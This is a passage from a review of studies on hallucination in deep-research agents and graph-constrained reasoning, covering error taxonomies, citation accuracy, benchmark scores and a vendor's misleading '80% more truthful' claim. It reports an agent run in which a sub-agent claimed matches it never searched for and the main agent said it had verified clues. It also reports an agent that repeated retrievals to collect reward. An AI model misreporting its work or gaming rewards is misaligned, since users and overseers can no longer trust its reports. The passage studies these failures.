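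Propagation affected at most 1.8% of planned actions. Zhan and colleagues call it relatively rare but name it as one of the two main causes of failure. The figure leaves out later claims that repeat an earlier hallucination. To find those, the researchers linked two false claims whenever one logically implied the other, in the three agents whose records were detailed enough. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain of linked claims came in the first third of the run.

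That result shows when chains begin, but not what share of all hallucinations belong to a chain. Two false claims can also agree without one causing the other, for example because the agent misread the same abstract twice. The study is therefore weak evidence for the common view that one early mistake causes many later ones in a run. Fabrication, misattribution and ignored conditions were all far more common than actions built on earlier hallucinations.

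The results on unused evidence are more worrying for discovery. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by topic. Among the most relevant quarter, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, so they seem to favour findings that many passages repeat. They could therefore overlook a paper that bridges two fields, since it may be the only one of its kind.

Results on the unanswerable questions again show why abstention has to be counted. Gemini recognised none of the 25 as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent correctly declined 80% of them, but it got none of the 25 questions with short, checkable answers right.

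### Where a run first goes wrong

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, marked where errors enter a run. They gave 465 tasks from three benchmarks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each running in two agent frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work with a single aim, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed error spans, and two human experts checked them against the full record.

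A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses don't count, nor do mistakes from which the agent recovers. The researchers sorted the errors into 18 faults in six families:

| Family | Faults |
|---|---|
| Constraint handling | Misreading a condition, failing to check it, relaxing it, or giving the answer in the wrong format |
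| Search and retrieval | Drifting from the goal, considering the wrong candidates, or writing a poor query |
| Evidence grounding | Failing to verify a source, misusing it, or committing to an unsupported claim |
| Entity mapping | Confusing two things, attaching a fact to the wrong one, or losing track of earlier context |
| Information processing | Extracting, calculating or aggregating wrongly |
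| Process control | Clinging to an early idea, or managing the run badly |

Experts found at least one error span in 67.7% of the runs. The rate was 97.3% among runs that gave a wrong answer and 36.9% among those that gave a right one. These figures imply that about half of all runs gave a wrong answer, and that just over a quarter of the runs with an error still reached the right one.

In one such run, the agent had to find the title of a 2008 essay on a 19th-century war. The question gave several clues about the author, including seven talks given in 2018 and 2019 on the Siege of Leningrad. The main agent handed the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched all seven. The record contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and said it had also verified the other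 clues. It gave the correct title, so a test that scores only the answer would count this run as a complete success.

In another run, an early guess led to a wrong answer. The task was to identify a snooker match from details of its scores, the losing player and the referee. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the conditions. It then used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser, although Zhao had won the final. It ran further searches to confirm details of the referee instead of looking for other matches.

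Errors were rare while agents were searching and common when they drew conclusions. Experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Part of this difference comes from the definition of an error, which doesn't include a search that misses the crucial paper. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that better retrieval, with or without a graph, would remove most errors, because many occur after the agent has gathered its material.

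Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models can find the errors afterwards. They selected 1,000 of the annotated runs with clear, checkable errors. Each model either read the whole run and listed the faulty spans, or followed a procedure called DRIFT. DRIFT lists the claims the agent relied on, checks what in the record supports each one, and traces which later spans depend on the unsupported claims.

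| Model | F1, plain reading | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain reading | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT in effect builds a small claim graph of the run, and the large gain in F1 is some evidence that explicit links help with checking. Locating the first error remained hard, and no model did so more than 12% of the time on the 400 hardest runs. Newer models would probably do better. In the snooker run, most models that only read the record noticed the confusion between winner and loser but not the premature guess behind it. In the essay run, many found nothing wrong.

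### Citation errors in finished reports

Invented sources and real sources that don't support the claim currently occur at very different rates. *MuninAI* (2026) credits an earlier system, CiteTracer, with checking for each error separately.

Models invent sources most often when they write from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the combined figure was 35.3%.

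Search considerably lowers the rate of invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't work and weren't in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The two deep research agents averaged 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models that did a single round of search. But the rate was 13.3% for Gemini's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so long runs don't necessarily produce more invented addresses.

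When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it had been 16.0%. The tool doesn't use a graph, and it doesn't test whether a page supports the claim it is cited for.

Citations that don't support their claims are much more common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used a language model to compare each claim with its source. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

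The researchers then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

This is worse than the $p^n$ formula implies. The formula assumes constant accuracy, so a longer report would contain more errors only because it has more citations, but here individual citations also became less reliable. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The scoring may add to the decline, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report that cites less often would lose points for that alone.

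*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that combining sources is the weak point. It examined three open-source systems in which several agents search and pass notes to an orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of cases. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

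In AI-Q's final reports, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, or roughly 13% of the sentences that needed a citation, which is close to the fabrication rates Zhan and colleagues found. The other errors were citation mistakes, such as a missing source for a claim that the agent's notes supported. In the other two systems' reports, the cited sources supported far fewer of these sentences (28.5% and 7.1%).

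Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator and the rest to agents earlier in the process. These figures probably understate how often errors spread. The tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first fault, so if an earlier agent invents a claim and the orchestrator drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Replacing the notes with extracts from the sources raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked equally well.

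Invented references have also entered the literature that agents search. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that final checks for ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. *MuninAI* cites an estimate of about 146,000 such citations in 2025 preprints and journals. A citation graph built from reference lists could therefore contain papers that do not exist.

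### What a graph can check

A program needs little computation to check whether a graph contains a particular link. In the essay run, an agent that needed a recorded link for each of the seven talks would have had to search for the missing ones or admit that it hadn't confirmed them. A lookup would not have helped in the snooker run, because Zhao did turn professional in 2016, and the agent's mistake was to use that year for the loser. A formal query for the loser's first professional year could have prevented this, but only if the agent had translated the question correctly.

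A lookup can't show that a link is true, that the agent understood the question, or that the conclusion follows. The table shows how these limits apply to the main errors found in agents' runs and reports.

| Error | What a graph can contribute | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| The cited paper doesn't exist | A lookup finds no matching paper | The graph may lack a real paper or include an invented one |
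| The cited paper doesn't support the claim | A stored link leads to the passage it came from | Whether the passage supports the sentence in the report |
| The agent invents a relation | A lookup finds no such link | The relation may be real but unrecorded, and recorded links may be extraction errors |
| The agent attaches a fact to the wrong thing | A query that specifies the role, such as "loser", excludes the wrong one | Whether the graph and the query assign the roles correctly |
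| The agent ignores retrieved evidence | A list of linked papers shows which ones the report leaves out | Whether the omitted papers matter |
| The agent misreads the question or drops a condition | A query can enforce any condition the agent includes | Whether the agent included every condition and understood it |
| The agent builds on an earlier error | If the agent records its claims as a graph, links show what depends on the faulty one | Which claim was wrong in the first place |
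| The agent miscalculates | Links can lead to the original numbers | The calculation |
| The agent draws a false conclusion from true facts | The path shows which facts the agent combined | Whether the conclusion follows from them |

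## Whether reasoning along graph paths prevents invented steps

A lookup can catch an invented link only after an agent has written it. A stricter approach prevents invented links by letting the model reason only along links that exist. Three systems from 2023 and 2024 come closest to this approach. Their developers tested them on questions about people, places and events, which the systems answered from Freebase, a public knowledge graph built by volunteers and closed in 2016. The two main benchmarks are WebQSP, whose questions require following one or two links, and CWQ, whose questions require following up to four.

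### Think-on-Graph

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, let a language model explore the graph one hop at a time and keep only the best few paths. The system handles a question in four steps:

1. The model picks out the things that the question names, and the program finds their nodes.
2. The program lists every type of link at those nodes, and the model keeps the three that look most relevant.
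3. The program lists the nodes at the other end of those links, and the model again keeps the best three.
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If not, the system repeats steps 2 to 4 one hop further out, up to three hops.

This takes at most 22 model calls. With GPT-4, the better of two versions answered 82.6% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 reasoning without the graph. On CWQ the figures were 69.5% and 46.0%. The gap generally widened as questions needed more hops, which fits the prediction that links help most in long chains. However, these figures measure only correct answers, and a model can reach a correct answer through an invented step.

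The system outperformed ChatGPT alone only when it kept several paths. On a sample of 1,000 WebQSP questions, ChatGPT scored 76.2% with several paths, 46.1% with only the most plausible path at each hop, and 62.0% without a graph. Following a single path from the graph was worse than using no graph, presumably because a wrong choice at one hop affects every later hop.

The system also relies on the model's memory when the graph lacks a fact. One example question asks for the majority party in the country that contains Canberra. Freebase had no "majority party" link, but the model found a link from Australia to its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and supplied his party from memory. The answer was right, but a strict rule against using facts from outside the graph would forbid that last step. If three hops don't produce enough evidence, the model answers entirely from memory.

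### Reasoning on Graphs

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model plans the whole route before it sees any of the nodes on it. For the question "Who is the child of Alice?", the plan might be "married to, father of". The program starts at Alice's node and retrieves every path that fits the plan, such as "Alice, married to Bob, father of Charlie". The model then reads these paths and answers. The lookup removes invented routes because a plan that matches nothing in the graph returns no paths.

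A language model has no built-in information about which relations a particular graph contains, so Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, on the benchmarks' training questions. They used the shortest paths from the entities in each question to its correct answer as examples of good plans. The system scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ.

Replacing the planned paths with random ones from the graph lowered F1 on WebQSP from 70.8% to 35.2%, well below the 49.7% that the model reached with no paths. Real paths can thus do considerable harm if they are unrelated to the question, although on CWQ random paths were slightly better than none, at 37.6% compared with 33.8%.

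### Graph-Constrained Reasoning

In both of these systems, the model can still write something that the graph doesn't contain. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, block this while the model is writing a path. One of their test questions asks who Niall Ferguson's wife is. The system answers it as follows:

1. The program finds Ferguson's node and lists every path of up to two hops from it.
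2. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the text into tokens, and stores the results in a prefix tree, which groups together paths that begin the same way.
3. A fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters begins to write a path. At each token, the program consults the tree and rules out every token that would leave a stored path.
4. When the path is complete, the program lifts the restriction and the model writes a tentative answer.
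5. The model produces ten paths and answers in parallel. A larger, general model reads them all and writes the final answer.

The third step multiplies the model's usual probability for each token by a factor that is either 0 or 1:

$$\text{score}(w) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) \times C(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of the path. $C$ is 1 if the text so far is the beginning of a stored path and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model has written "Niall Ferguson, children" and gives a probability of 0.6 to an invented child's name and 0.3 to "Thomas". $C$ is 0 for the invented name, so its score is zero and the model continues with "Thomas".

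In the actual test, the model without the restriction invented a daughter, gave her a mother, and named that woman as Ferguson's wife. With the restriction, it wrote that Ferguson has a child, Thomas Ferguson, who has a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, and correctly gave her name as the answer.

The table gives the main scores as percentages. Graph-Constrained Reasoning gets credit if any of its answers to a question is right, while the other two papers describe scoring only the top answer. F1 also counts wrong and missing answers, so it gives a fairer comparison.

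| System | Final model | WebQSP, correct | CWQ, correct | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 69.5 | – | – |
| Reasoning on Graphs | Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 75.8 | 74.1 | 61.7 |

The newest system's F1 score is 3.3 points higher than that of Reasoning on Graphs on WebQSP and 5.5 points higher on CWQ, though its stronger final model may explain some of the difference. It is also quick because it makes two model calls per question, compared with an average of almost twelve for Think-on-Graph.

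The two-hop limit matters for long chains, such as a research run of fifty steps. On CWQ, F1 was 62.4% for two-hop questions but 43.8% for those with three or more hops. On WebQSP, storing paths of three or four hops lowered performance because the model had more irrelevant paths to choose from.

### What "zero hallucination" means

Luo and colleagues report "zero reasoning hallucination", which they define as every generated path existing in the graph. They tested what happens without the restriction that keeps the model to paths in the graph. Among correct answers on CWQ, the share of paths that existed in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. This is strong evidence that the restriction prevents invented links, the kind of hallucination that explicit links should reduce most.

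On CWQ, removing the invented steps hardly changed the share of questions answered correctly. But on WebQSP, both accuracy and the share of real paths dropped when the restriction was off.

A path can exist in the graph and still be irrelevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a link to a government position she had held and from there to its jurisdiction, Queensland. The correct answer was the district of South Brisbane. Every step was in the graph, so a reader who checked the path would find nothing invented. Queensland is also a plausible answer, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

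Choosing a relevant path depends much more on training than on restricting the model to real paths. When a Llama model of the same size but without fine-tuning chose the paths and ChatGPT wrote the final answers, the system got only 28.3% of WebQSP questions right, compared with 59.3% for ChatGPT alone. The restriction was the same as in the full system, so the Llama model was choosing real paths that still lowered ChatGPT's accuracy. After fine-tuning, the score rose to 92.7%.

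Even the trained model chose many unhelpful paths. When Luo and colleagues removed the larger model and used the tentative answers directly, precision on CWQ was 32.8%. Some wrong answers are expected because the ten paths are meant to offer alternatives. The larger model raised precision to 61.1% by selecting among them, but its output is unrestricted, so the guarantee covers only the paths and not the final answer.

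A link can also be false or out of date. Think-on-Graph had to name the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. It correctly followed links from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies and on to Bright House Field, but the stadium had since changed its name. Sun and colleagues use this case to show that a visible path helps a person find and correct the faulty link. This is an advantage over an answer from memory, but someone must first suspect that the answer is wrong.

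Even a path of true links may not support the conclusion. The Alice example assumes that a husband's child is also his wife's, but Charlie could come from an earlier marriage. The Ferguson path has the same flaw, since two people can have a child together without being married. The system's answer was correct because Ferguson did marry Thomas's mother, but the path doesn't contain that fact. Swanson and Smalheiser warned that true facts can lead to a false conclusion, and restricting the model to real links doesn't prevent this.

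### When the graph lacks the link

An incomplete graph creates a different problem, because blocking invented links doesn't supply missing ones or make the model stop when the right path is absent. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, Graph-Constrained Reasoning answered "Ken Barlow". Freebase had no link from the character to the actor, William Roache. Similarly, if someone deleted the link between Thomas Ferguson and his mother, the prefix tree would still contain other paths from Ferguson's node. The model could easily write one of those and give whatever was at the end of it as the answer.

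Changing the graph gives a rough measure of how much coverage matters. Sun and colleagues ran Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT on the same questions using either Freebase, the source of the benchmarks, or Wikidata, a larger public graph.

| Source of facts | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.0% | 37.6% |
| Wikidata | 68.6% | 54.9% |
| Freebase | 76.2% | 58.8% |

When Wikidata replaced the graph used to build the questions, more than half of the benefit of using a graph disappeared on WebQSP, but most of it remained on CWQ. Missing links are only one possible reason for the loss. Wikidata nodes can also have hundreds of links, which makes choosing among them harder, and the two graphs may name the same answer differently. An experiment that deleted known links from a single graph would separate the effect of missing links from these other causes, especially if it counted false answers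 and abstentions separately.

When the graph has a gap, Think-on-Graph lets the model fill it from memory. This helps with questions like the one about the Australian party, but it also lets the model invent steps again. Graph-Constrained Reasoning uses only paths that exist in the graph, but sometimes offers the wrong one. In a literature search, it would often be best for the agent to report that it found no path and search the papers instead.

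### Answers from memory

A model may also be able to answer without the graph, and the path it writes may then have little to do with how it reached the answer. In one test with the restriction off, the fine-tuned Llama model wrote that the American footballer JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he came from Mobile, Alabama. The answer contradicts the path, so it can't have come from it. With the restriction on, the model wrote a path to Mobile and gave the same answer. A reader would take that path as the reason for the answer, although the model could evidently answer without it.

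Sun and colleagues checked whether Think-on-Graph's correct answers came from the graph or from the model's own knowledge. Roughly 20% relied only on the model's knowledge, and around 7% needed both. In another analysis, 21% of correct answers came with paths that shared no relations with the benchmark's reference path. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the system found new routes to the answer. But the model could have answered some of these questions from memory and given an unrelated path, since the 21% is close to the 20% that relied only on its own knowledge.

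An example from Reasoning on Graphs shows how a model can rely on memory even when its answer follows a correct path. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. The program retrieved two paths with identical relations, both through the St. Louis Cardinals. One ended at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, where the team holds its spring training. The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer, but nothing in the paths distinguishes the two stadiums, so it must have used prior knowledge or guessed.

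### "Clearing the FoG"

In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often graph agents retrieve the evidence for their answers. They are a different group from the one that developed Think-on-Graph. They call an answer correct if it matches the reference, reached if it appears among the results of the agent's graph queries, and supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it.

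To measure support, they record every triple that the graph returns during a run. If $T$ is the set of returned triples and $S$ is the set that supports the reference answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Suppose someone asks which food lowers the blood property that is raised in patients with Raynaud's. The answer needs two triples, one linking Raynaud's to blood viscosity and one linking fish oil to lower viscosity. An agent that remembers Swanson's work might retrieve only the second. It would still reach the correct answer, but its coverage would be 50% because it retrieved one of the two triples.

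The most demanding test, GTSQA, has 1,622 questions about Wikidata and lists the supporting triples for each answer. Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph used GPT-4o-mini without extra training. KG-R1 is a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning, and FoG is the agent that Sun and colleagues developed.

| Agent | Correct | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 39.3% | 35.7% | 25.4% |
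| Think-on-Graph | 42.4% | 51.0% | 37.3% |
| KG-R1 | 47.7% | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| FoG | 50.5% | 65.3% | 58.6% |

Plan-on-Graph gave more correct answers than it reached in the graph, so at least 9.2% of its correct answers never appeared in anything the graph returned. The true share is higher if the agent ever reached the right answer and then gave a wrong one, as the other three agents clearly did. FoG reached the answer to 65.3% of the questions but got only 50.5% right, so it answered wrongly at least 23% of the time when the right answer was in its results. Wang and colleagues likewise found that research agents make most of their errors after gathering their material.

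Coverage shows whether a reader could check the answer from what the agent retrieved, and even FoG missed about 41% of the reference triples. An answer with low coverage may still be supported, because a question can have more than one valid set of supporting triples. An agent could also retrieve every triple and still answer from memory, so high coverage doesn't prove that it used the evidence.

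Sun and colleagues also ran the two later designs on GTSQA. Reasoning on Graphs answered 42.5% of the questions correctly and Graph-Constrained Reasoning 37.5%. Graph-Constrained Reasoning, which can't write an invented path, did worse than Think-on-Graph, although both used GPT-4o-mini for their final answers. If the researchers kept the two-hop limit, that would help explain the low score, because GTSQA has questions of up to four hops.

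On WikiWebQuestions, an easier benchmark, GPT-4o-mini answered 68.1% of the questions without a graph. Think-on-Graph raised this to only 72.8% and Graph-Constrained Reasoning to 71.3%. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a system reasons along links, because the model can answer most of the questions without them.

### Rewarding the evidence

Sun and colleagues blame the training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for the right answer, so an agent that recalls the answer from memory gets the same reward as one that finds all the evidence. Rewarding an agent for finding the evidence requires knowing which triples support each answer, and identifying them for existing questions takes a lot of work.

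To fix this, the researchers build the questions from the evidence. A language model writes a simple question from one or more triples, such as "Which food lowers blood viscosity?" It then replaces a named thing with a description that takes another step to resolve, such as "the property of blood that is raised in patients with Raynaud's". Each replacement adds triples to the list of evidence. The researchers made 6,588 questions this way from Wikidata, each with one to three hops.

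During training, the agent's reward for full coverage equals its reward for a correct answer that it also reached. The agent gets credit for each supporting triple only the first time it retrieves it. When the researchers rewarded every retrieval instead, the agent learned to fetch the same triples again. The share of repeat queries rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage fell.

Removing the reward for evidence, with the same questions and starting model, lowered coverage on GTSQA from 58.6% to 51.4% and correct answers from 50.5% to 47.0%. Basing a reward on a language model's judgment of the reasoning was less effective, with coverage of 53.4%. Training can therefore get an agent to retrieve more of its evidence without losing accuracy, though the improvement is modest.

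A path can also connect two entities without supporting the answer. To create reference triples for WikiWebQuestions, a language model checked whether candidate paths supported the answers. For a question about the town where Justin Bieber grew up, it rejected links showing that Bieber and Waterloo were both connected to Canada. Three people who reviewed 200 of these paths agreed with the model's decisions 93% of the time.

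*GraphScout* (Ying, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar training but gives the agent much more freedom. A strong model explores a graph and writes questions, answers and lists of the nodes it used as clues. A smaller model then learns mainly from rewards for correct answers, with an additional reward based on the clues. The smaller model can write its own database queries, so it can count or filter nodes as well as follow links. Across five subject areas, a model with four billion parameters outperformed untrained agents built on much larger models by an average of 16.7%. This is a good argument for training agents to explore graphs, but performance on questions alone doesn't show that the answers are based on the clues.

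### How rarely studies measured hallucination

Research on these systems often presents higher accuracy as evidence of less hallucination. Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, chose nine papers from a literature search for detailed review, including those on Think-on-Graph and Reasoning on Graphs. They list all nine as addressing hallucination, but the results they tabulate all measure correct answers or, for one medical system, how well it predicts patients' outcomes. None measures the rate of invented facts, unsupported claims or false reasoning steps.

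The reviewers report relative improvements in accuracy of 4% to 320% on benchmarks that test answers against a knowledge base, and conclude that graphs make hallucination less likely. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a model that abstains less often can give more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Think-on-Graph provides somewhat better evidence, because Sun and colleagues sorted its errors. On one benchmark, GrailQA, the system reduced hallucinations by about 50% even though it refused to answer about 60% less often. But they counted wrong answers in general as hallucinations, so the figures don't distinguish an invented link from a badly chosen path or an outdated fact.

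A true statement can also be counted as a hallucination if it doesn't match a benchmark's answer key. When ChatGPT answered the World Series question without a graph, it named Sportsman's Park, which was the Cardinals' home in 1946. Luo and colleagues present this as an example of hallucination because the expected answer is the team's current stadium. The question is ambiguous, and ChatGPT's reasoning contains no invented facts.

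### From Freebase to research papers

Most of these results were obtained under conditions that a graph of research papers doesn't offer. The questions in WebQSP and CWQ were built on Freebase, so the graph usually contains a path to the answer. Luo and colleagues also assume that the names in each question have already been matched to the right nodes. A researcher's question has neither advantage, and the extractors may have missed the relation that matters most.

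Training data is another difficulty. The path-writing model in Graph-Constrained Reasoning was trained on about 30,000 questions with known answers, and the system worked poorly without that training. Few scientific fields have such a set of questions. The trained model did transfer to a medical graph outside its training data, where it raised GPT-4o-mini's score on medical exam questions from 75% to 79% and ChatGPT's from 64% to 66%. The test had only 100 questions, so those gains amount to four and two more correct answers.

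Links extracted from papers are also less reliable than those in Freebase. People wrote and corrected the facts in Freebase, and many of those facts, such as a person's birthplace, hold without conditions. Extracted links can be wrong or leave out a condition, so a guarantee that a path exists in the graph gives less assurance that its steps are true.

Restricting a model to recorded links could even make extraction errors harder to detect. If an extractor has wrongly linked olive oil to lower blood viscosity, a model that must follow the graph can write a path from Raynaud's to olive oil that matches the graph at every step, without reading the passage that contradicts the link.

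## Whether graph retrieval reduces unsupported claims in written answers

Most literature assistants retrieve evidence, sometimes using links, and then let the model write freely instead of restricting it to paths in a graph. Any reduction in hallucination therefore has to come from the evidence the model reads. Few experiments have measured this directly. One, from Newcastle University, counted wrong answers and refusals separately, but its results are easy to misread.

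### The Newcastle experiment

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 510 questions from MoNaCo, a benchmark of human-written questions that need facts from many Wikipedia articles. One question asks for every battle between the Dutch and the English in the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and the winner of each.

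The model answered under three conditions. In the first, it could search for passages by meaning and use a calculator. In the second, it had nine more tools, which let it find articles by title, read their section headings, open sections and follow links between articles. In the third, it had no tools and answered from memory. In all three, the researchers instructed it to answer "unknown" if it didn't know. They ran each condition three times, and another model, Llama 4 Maverick, compared the answers with the benchmark's. The table gives median counts, so the first column doesn't add up to 510.

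| Outcome | Vector search | Vector search and graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 58 (11%) | 142 (28%) | 174 (34%) |
| Wrong or incomplete | 84 (16%) | 191 (37%) | 301 (59%) |
| "Unknown" | 363 (71%) | 177 (35%) | 35 (7%) |
| Correct share of attempted answers (calculated here) | 41% | 43% | 37% |

Wedge and colleagues found that graph tools reduced wrong answers by 37%, from 301 to 191, compared with a model that had no retrieval, but more than doubled them compared with vector search. Their abstract says that graph tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers, but in their counts it was the number of refusals that halved.

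With the graph tools, the model attempted 333 questions instead of 142, and gave 84 more correct answers and 107 more wrong ones. The extra wrong answers don't mean that the tools made the model less truthful, because an attempted answer was about as likely to be right with the tools as without them, as the last row of the table shows.

Some of the "wrong" answers were only incomplete, such as a list of battles with one missing. A second scoring method separates these from answers that contain something false. By that method, the share of all questions that received an answer with at least one false item was 10% with vector search, 26% with graph tools and 42% without retrieval. As a share of attempted answers, the figures were 35%, 39% and 45%. Vector search's slight lead over graph tools on this second measure is too small to mean much, because the judge was inconsistent. In one run, it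 rated 14 of the graph agent's answers fully correct under one method and wrong under the other.

Incomplete retrieval can lead to a false answer even when the model invents nothing in the usual sense. When asked how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad, the vector agent identified the right years but missed some of the novels, so its total was too low. With the graph tools, the model answered correctly.

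Hallucination in this study means disagreement with the reference answer. Wedge and colleagues chose not to measure faithfulness to the retrieved text, partly because MoNaCo doesn't list the passages behind each answer. A model that remembered the right answer but found no evidence for it would get full marks. This matters because GPT-5.4 answered a third of the questions correctly without any sources.

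### "80% more truthful"

Wedge and colleagues combine right and wrong answers into two truthfulness scores, which rank the systems differently. The coarse score adds one point for each fully correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong or incomplete answer. The fine-grained score adds half a point for an incomplete answer with no false items, and subtracts only half a point for an answer that mixes true and false items. Both scores give zero for "Unknown".

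| Score | Vector search | Vector search and graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −31 | −49 | −127 |
| Fine-grained | 35 | 63 | 40.5 |

Of the three systems, vector search has the highest coarse score and the lowest fine-grained score. All three coarse scores are negative, so a program that answered "unknown" to every question would have scored higher than any of them.

Neo4j, which makes the graph database used in the experiment, advertises the fine-grained result. *Independent study*, an article by Neo4j's chief scientist, Webber, reports that agents with graph retrieval were 80% more "truthful" than agents with vector search alone. That figure comes from dividing 63 by 35, scores that differ by 28 points out of a possible 510. A ratio is a poor way to compare these scores, because each is gains minus losses and can be close to zero, where a small difference produces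 a large ratio.

Webber also lists "fewer hallucinations" among the advantages of graph retrieval over vector search, though the study found that graph retrieval gave more wrong answers. Webber writes that the graph system "successfully answered" 65.3% of the questions, but that is the share it attempted, and it got 28% fully right.

Neo4j funded the research, as both Webber and the researchers disclose. In the longer version of their paper, Wedge and colleagues state that the funding did not influence the design, analysis or interpretation. They also published the full counts, so readers can check the 80% figure.

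A reader can replace both scores with one that states the cost of an error openly. If $C$ is the number of correct answers, $W$ is the number of wrong ones, and one wrong answer cancels out $\lambda$ correct ones, the score is

$$S = C - \lambda W$$

With the counts in the first table, the score is $58 - 84\lambda$ for vector search, $142 - 191\lambda$ with graph tools and $174 - 301\lambda$ without retrieval. Answering without retrieval scores best when $\lambda$ is below 0.29, the graph tools score best between 0.29 and 0.79, and vector search scores best above that, although all three scores are negative by then. On the fine-grained counts, the graph tools score higher than vector search until $\lambda$ reaches about 1.5. For someone collecting ideas to check later, a wrong answer may do little harm, and the graph tools are clearly worth having. In a medical review, one false claim could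 easily outweigh several correct ones, and none of these systems would be good enough.

### Reading sections instead of following links

The agent with graph tools hardly used the graph to move between articles. It never called the shortest-path tool and very rarely looked up which articles were near a given one. It mostly searched for articles by title, looked at their section headings and summary boxes, and opened the sections it wanted. It seldom read whole articles. The vector agent saw only the passages its search returned, and often repeated similar searches while requesting more results.

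The experiment therefore mainly tests whether an agent benefits from being able to navigate within a document. Papers with tables of contents might provide much of that benefit, and Wedge and colleagues don't claim that a graph database is necessary.

The instructions differed too. Wedge and colleagues added guidance for the graph agent after early runs in which it read too many whole articles. They gave it an example sequence of searches, suggested running several at once, and told it to try a passage search before saying it didn't know. That last instruction alone could have reduced the number of refusals. The researchers consider the guidance part of their method, and they didn't test the tools one at a time.

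The comparison is otherwise fair. Both agents in this study searched the same articles, whereas in RAGSearch the vector agents had to search a far larger collection than the graph agents. The two agents here also used similar amounts of text, with a median of about 41,700 tokens per question for vector search and 45,700 with the graph tools. The study is good evidence that richer ways of reading a collection help an agent answer more questions, but it provides little evidence about whether recorded links prevent unsupported claims.

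### Citations with and without reasoning graphs

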